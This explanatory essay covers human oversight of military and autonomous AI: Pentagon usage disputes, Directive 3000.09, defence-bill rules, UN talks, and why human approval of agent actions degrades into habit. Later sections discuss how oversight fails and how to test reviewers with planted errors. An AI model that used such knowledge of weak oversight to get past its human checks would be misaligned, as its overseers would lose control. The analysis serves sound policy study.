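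O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report that American forces used Claude in January in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That success may have contributed to the dispute by making the Pentagon more eager for unrestricted use. But politics better explains the Pentagon's demand. Basumallik and colleagues note that Hegseth had already told the whole department that "speed wins" in an AI strategy memo of 9 January.

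Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It said that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, a judgment that better evidence could change. It objected to mass surveillance because of people's rights, and a more accurate model wouldn't remove that objection. Anyone making a commitment should state whether each limit depends on reliability or on rights, because a success should count only against limits that depend on reliability.

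The Pentagon can also get around limits set by a single supplier. In June Trump ordered it to speed up purchases of the most advanced models from several companies. A customer with several suppliers can replace one that refuses, so a limit in one company's contract is about as fragile as human approval at one trading firm.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued its main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Basumallik and colleagues cite the Congressional Research Service's reading that a person could assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

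The directive works mainly through review. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. Two of those officials and one other must approve it again before the military uses it. Some supervised defences against missile attacks, such as Patriot, don't need this review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when there is an "urgent military need", but the Pentagon must then tell Congress within 30 days.

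A waiver for urgent need is reasonable, but it removes the review when the pressure is highest. The notice to Congress makes it harder to waive the review quietly, although a weapon could be in use for a month before Congress heard about it.

The directive is also easy to change because the department it restrains can rewrite it. On 5 June 2026 Trump told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to produce an updated directive within 90 days. A few days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the annual defence bill that would write the existing review into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that this provision, if it survives, would effectively override the president's order.

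The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes rules that would require people to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, stop them and return them to manual control. The weapons would have to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses, which could help it avoid counting lucky escapes as successes. The rules would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing nuclear targets.

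The Senate Armed Services Committee was also trying to expand military AI. It urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and according to its summary, the bill permits a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. The bill would require the Pentagon's testing office to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. An independent tester without enough staff may have to rely on the developer's results.

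The text had not become law by late October. By the middle of that month, the full House had passed its own version, but in the Senate only the committee had passed one (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still asking Congress to include strong limits in the bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

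Politics seems to have influenced the committee more than any AI success did. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) interprets both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy after disagreements about the Iran war and other matters. The use of AI in that war probably made autonomous weapons a more urgent issue, but lawmakers had both the thousand targets a day and the school at Minab to consider.

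Writing the directive into law would move the power to change it from the people who want to use the weapons to members of Congress, who have to vote in public. The rule could still change, since Congress passes a new defence bill every year.

### The talks in Geneva

A national law can't settle rivalry between countries. On 21 November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to work on rules for autonomous weapons by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they promised to "elaborate" a possible accord but did not promise to make it binding. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

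The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. If each of 128 countries had an independent 1% chance of objecting, a proposal would pass only 28% of the time. In practice, the countries with the most advanced weapons have the strongest reasons to object.

Some observers want the willing countries to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons separately. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in 1997, and most countries joined their treaty, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. An autonomous weapons treaty without those three would leave most of the rivalry in place.

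The landmine treaty also shows how a waiting period can work between states. A country that withdraws must wait six months, or until the end of any war it is fighting. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 because of the threat from Russia and left in December. None was at war, so the delay gave them time to reconsider but didn't change the result. Their decision came from rivalry, since landmines had had no recent success that would explain it.

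Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to act before the weapons are common. According to ABC News, activists say that some forces have already deployed armed drones that can strike targets independently, but that their use isn't yet widespread. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". By 2028 more armies may have built their plans around these weapons, and a limit would then require them to give up more.

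### When human approval makes things worse

Most of these rules are based on the assumption that a human decision makes a machine safer. But a rule that requires human approval can make it less safe once people approve out of habit. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automatic classifier caught 89%, so a law that forced a company to replace the classifier with human approval would let far more dangerous commands through.

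Requiring both checks avoids that loss, but approval can still do harm. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't do the checking these policies require. Green argues that the policies can make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because officials can point to a human in charge. Elish (2019) calls that human a "moral crumple zone" in a paper of the same name, because the person takes the blame for a system they barely control. The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand was in a similar position.

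This objection is right about frequent, repetitive approvals, and a commitment to keep them forever would be a bad one. But if an organisation may remove approval whenever its reviewers have stopped paying attention, a manager who wants the agent to run alone can get the limit lifted just by sending the reviewers more requests than they can read.

The organisation should therefore have to try to fix the review before removing it. It could send reviewers ten important actions a day to approve or reject, instead of three hundred small ones, and let software handle the rest. If reviewers with a reasonable workload still catch fewer errors than the software does, the case for replacing them is much stronger.

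Habit is also less of a danger when decisions are rare. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. He wasn't reviewing hundreds of such warnings a day. One good decision doesn't prove that people are reliable in a nuclear crisis, but we can learn little about that from the evidence on tired software testers.

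### Protecting a procedure or an outcome

The dispute over human approval is partly about whether a rule should protect a procedure or an outcome. A procedural rule requires certain steps whatever their results, while an outcome rule sets a standard and lets the organisation choose how to meet it.

| | Procedural rule | Outcome rule |
|---|---|---|
| Example for an invoice agent | A clerk approves every payment | Fewer than 1 payment in 1,000 is wrong |
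| How an inspector checks it | Reads the approval log | Audits thousands of payments |
| Effect of a good year | None | Counts towards permission to act alone |
| Typical failure | The clerk stops reading | The record is too short to show rare disasters |

Outcome rules suit decisions that are frequent, reversible and easy to audit. If an agent pays 10,000 invoices a month and the firm can reverse most mistaken payments, a few months of audits will show whether the agent is better than the clerks. Under a procedural rule, the firm would ignore that evidence.

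No such record exists for nuclear launches, and nobody could safely collect one. Success at other tasks is weak evidence, so it should be hard to use as a reason for lifting the limit. The Senate committee's ban is procedural for good reason, but it would still need supporting rules on warning systems and targeting, because a president with a few minutes to decide may have little choice but to accept a machine's recommendation.

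Between these extremes, an organisation can keep the procedure and set an outcome standard for how well people carry it out. For example, it could plant 20 errors among the approvals each quarter and require the reviewers to catch at least 16. Reviewers who catch half of all errors would pass less than 1% of the time, and reviewers who catch 90% would pass about 96% of the time. If the organisation's reviewers failed, it would have to reduce their workload or add another check, and the agent couldn't gain authority until they passed. The agent's own successes wouldn't affect the result, so they couldn't hide poor reviewing.
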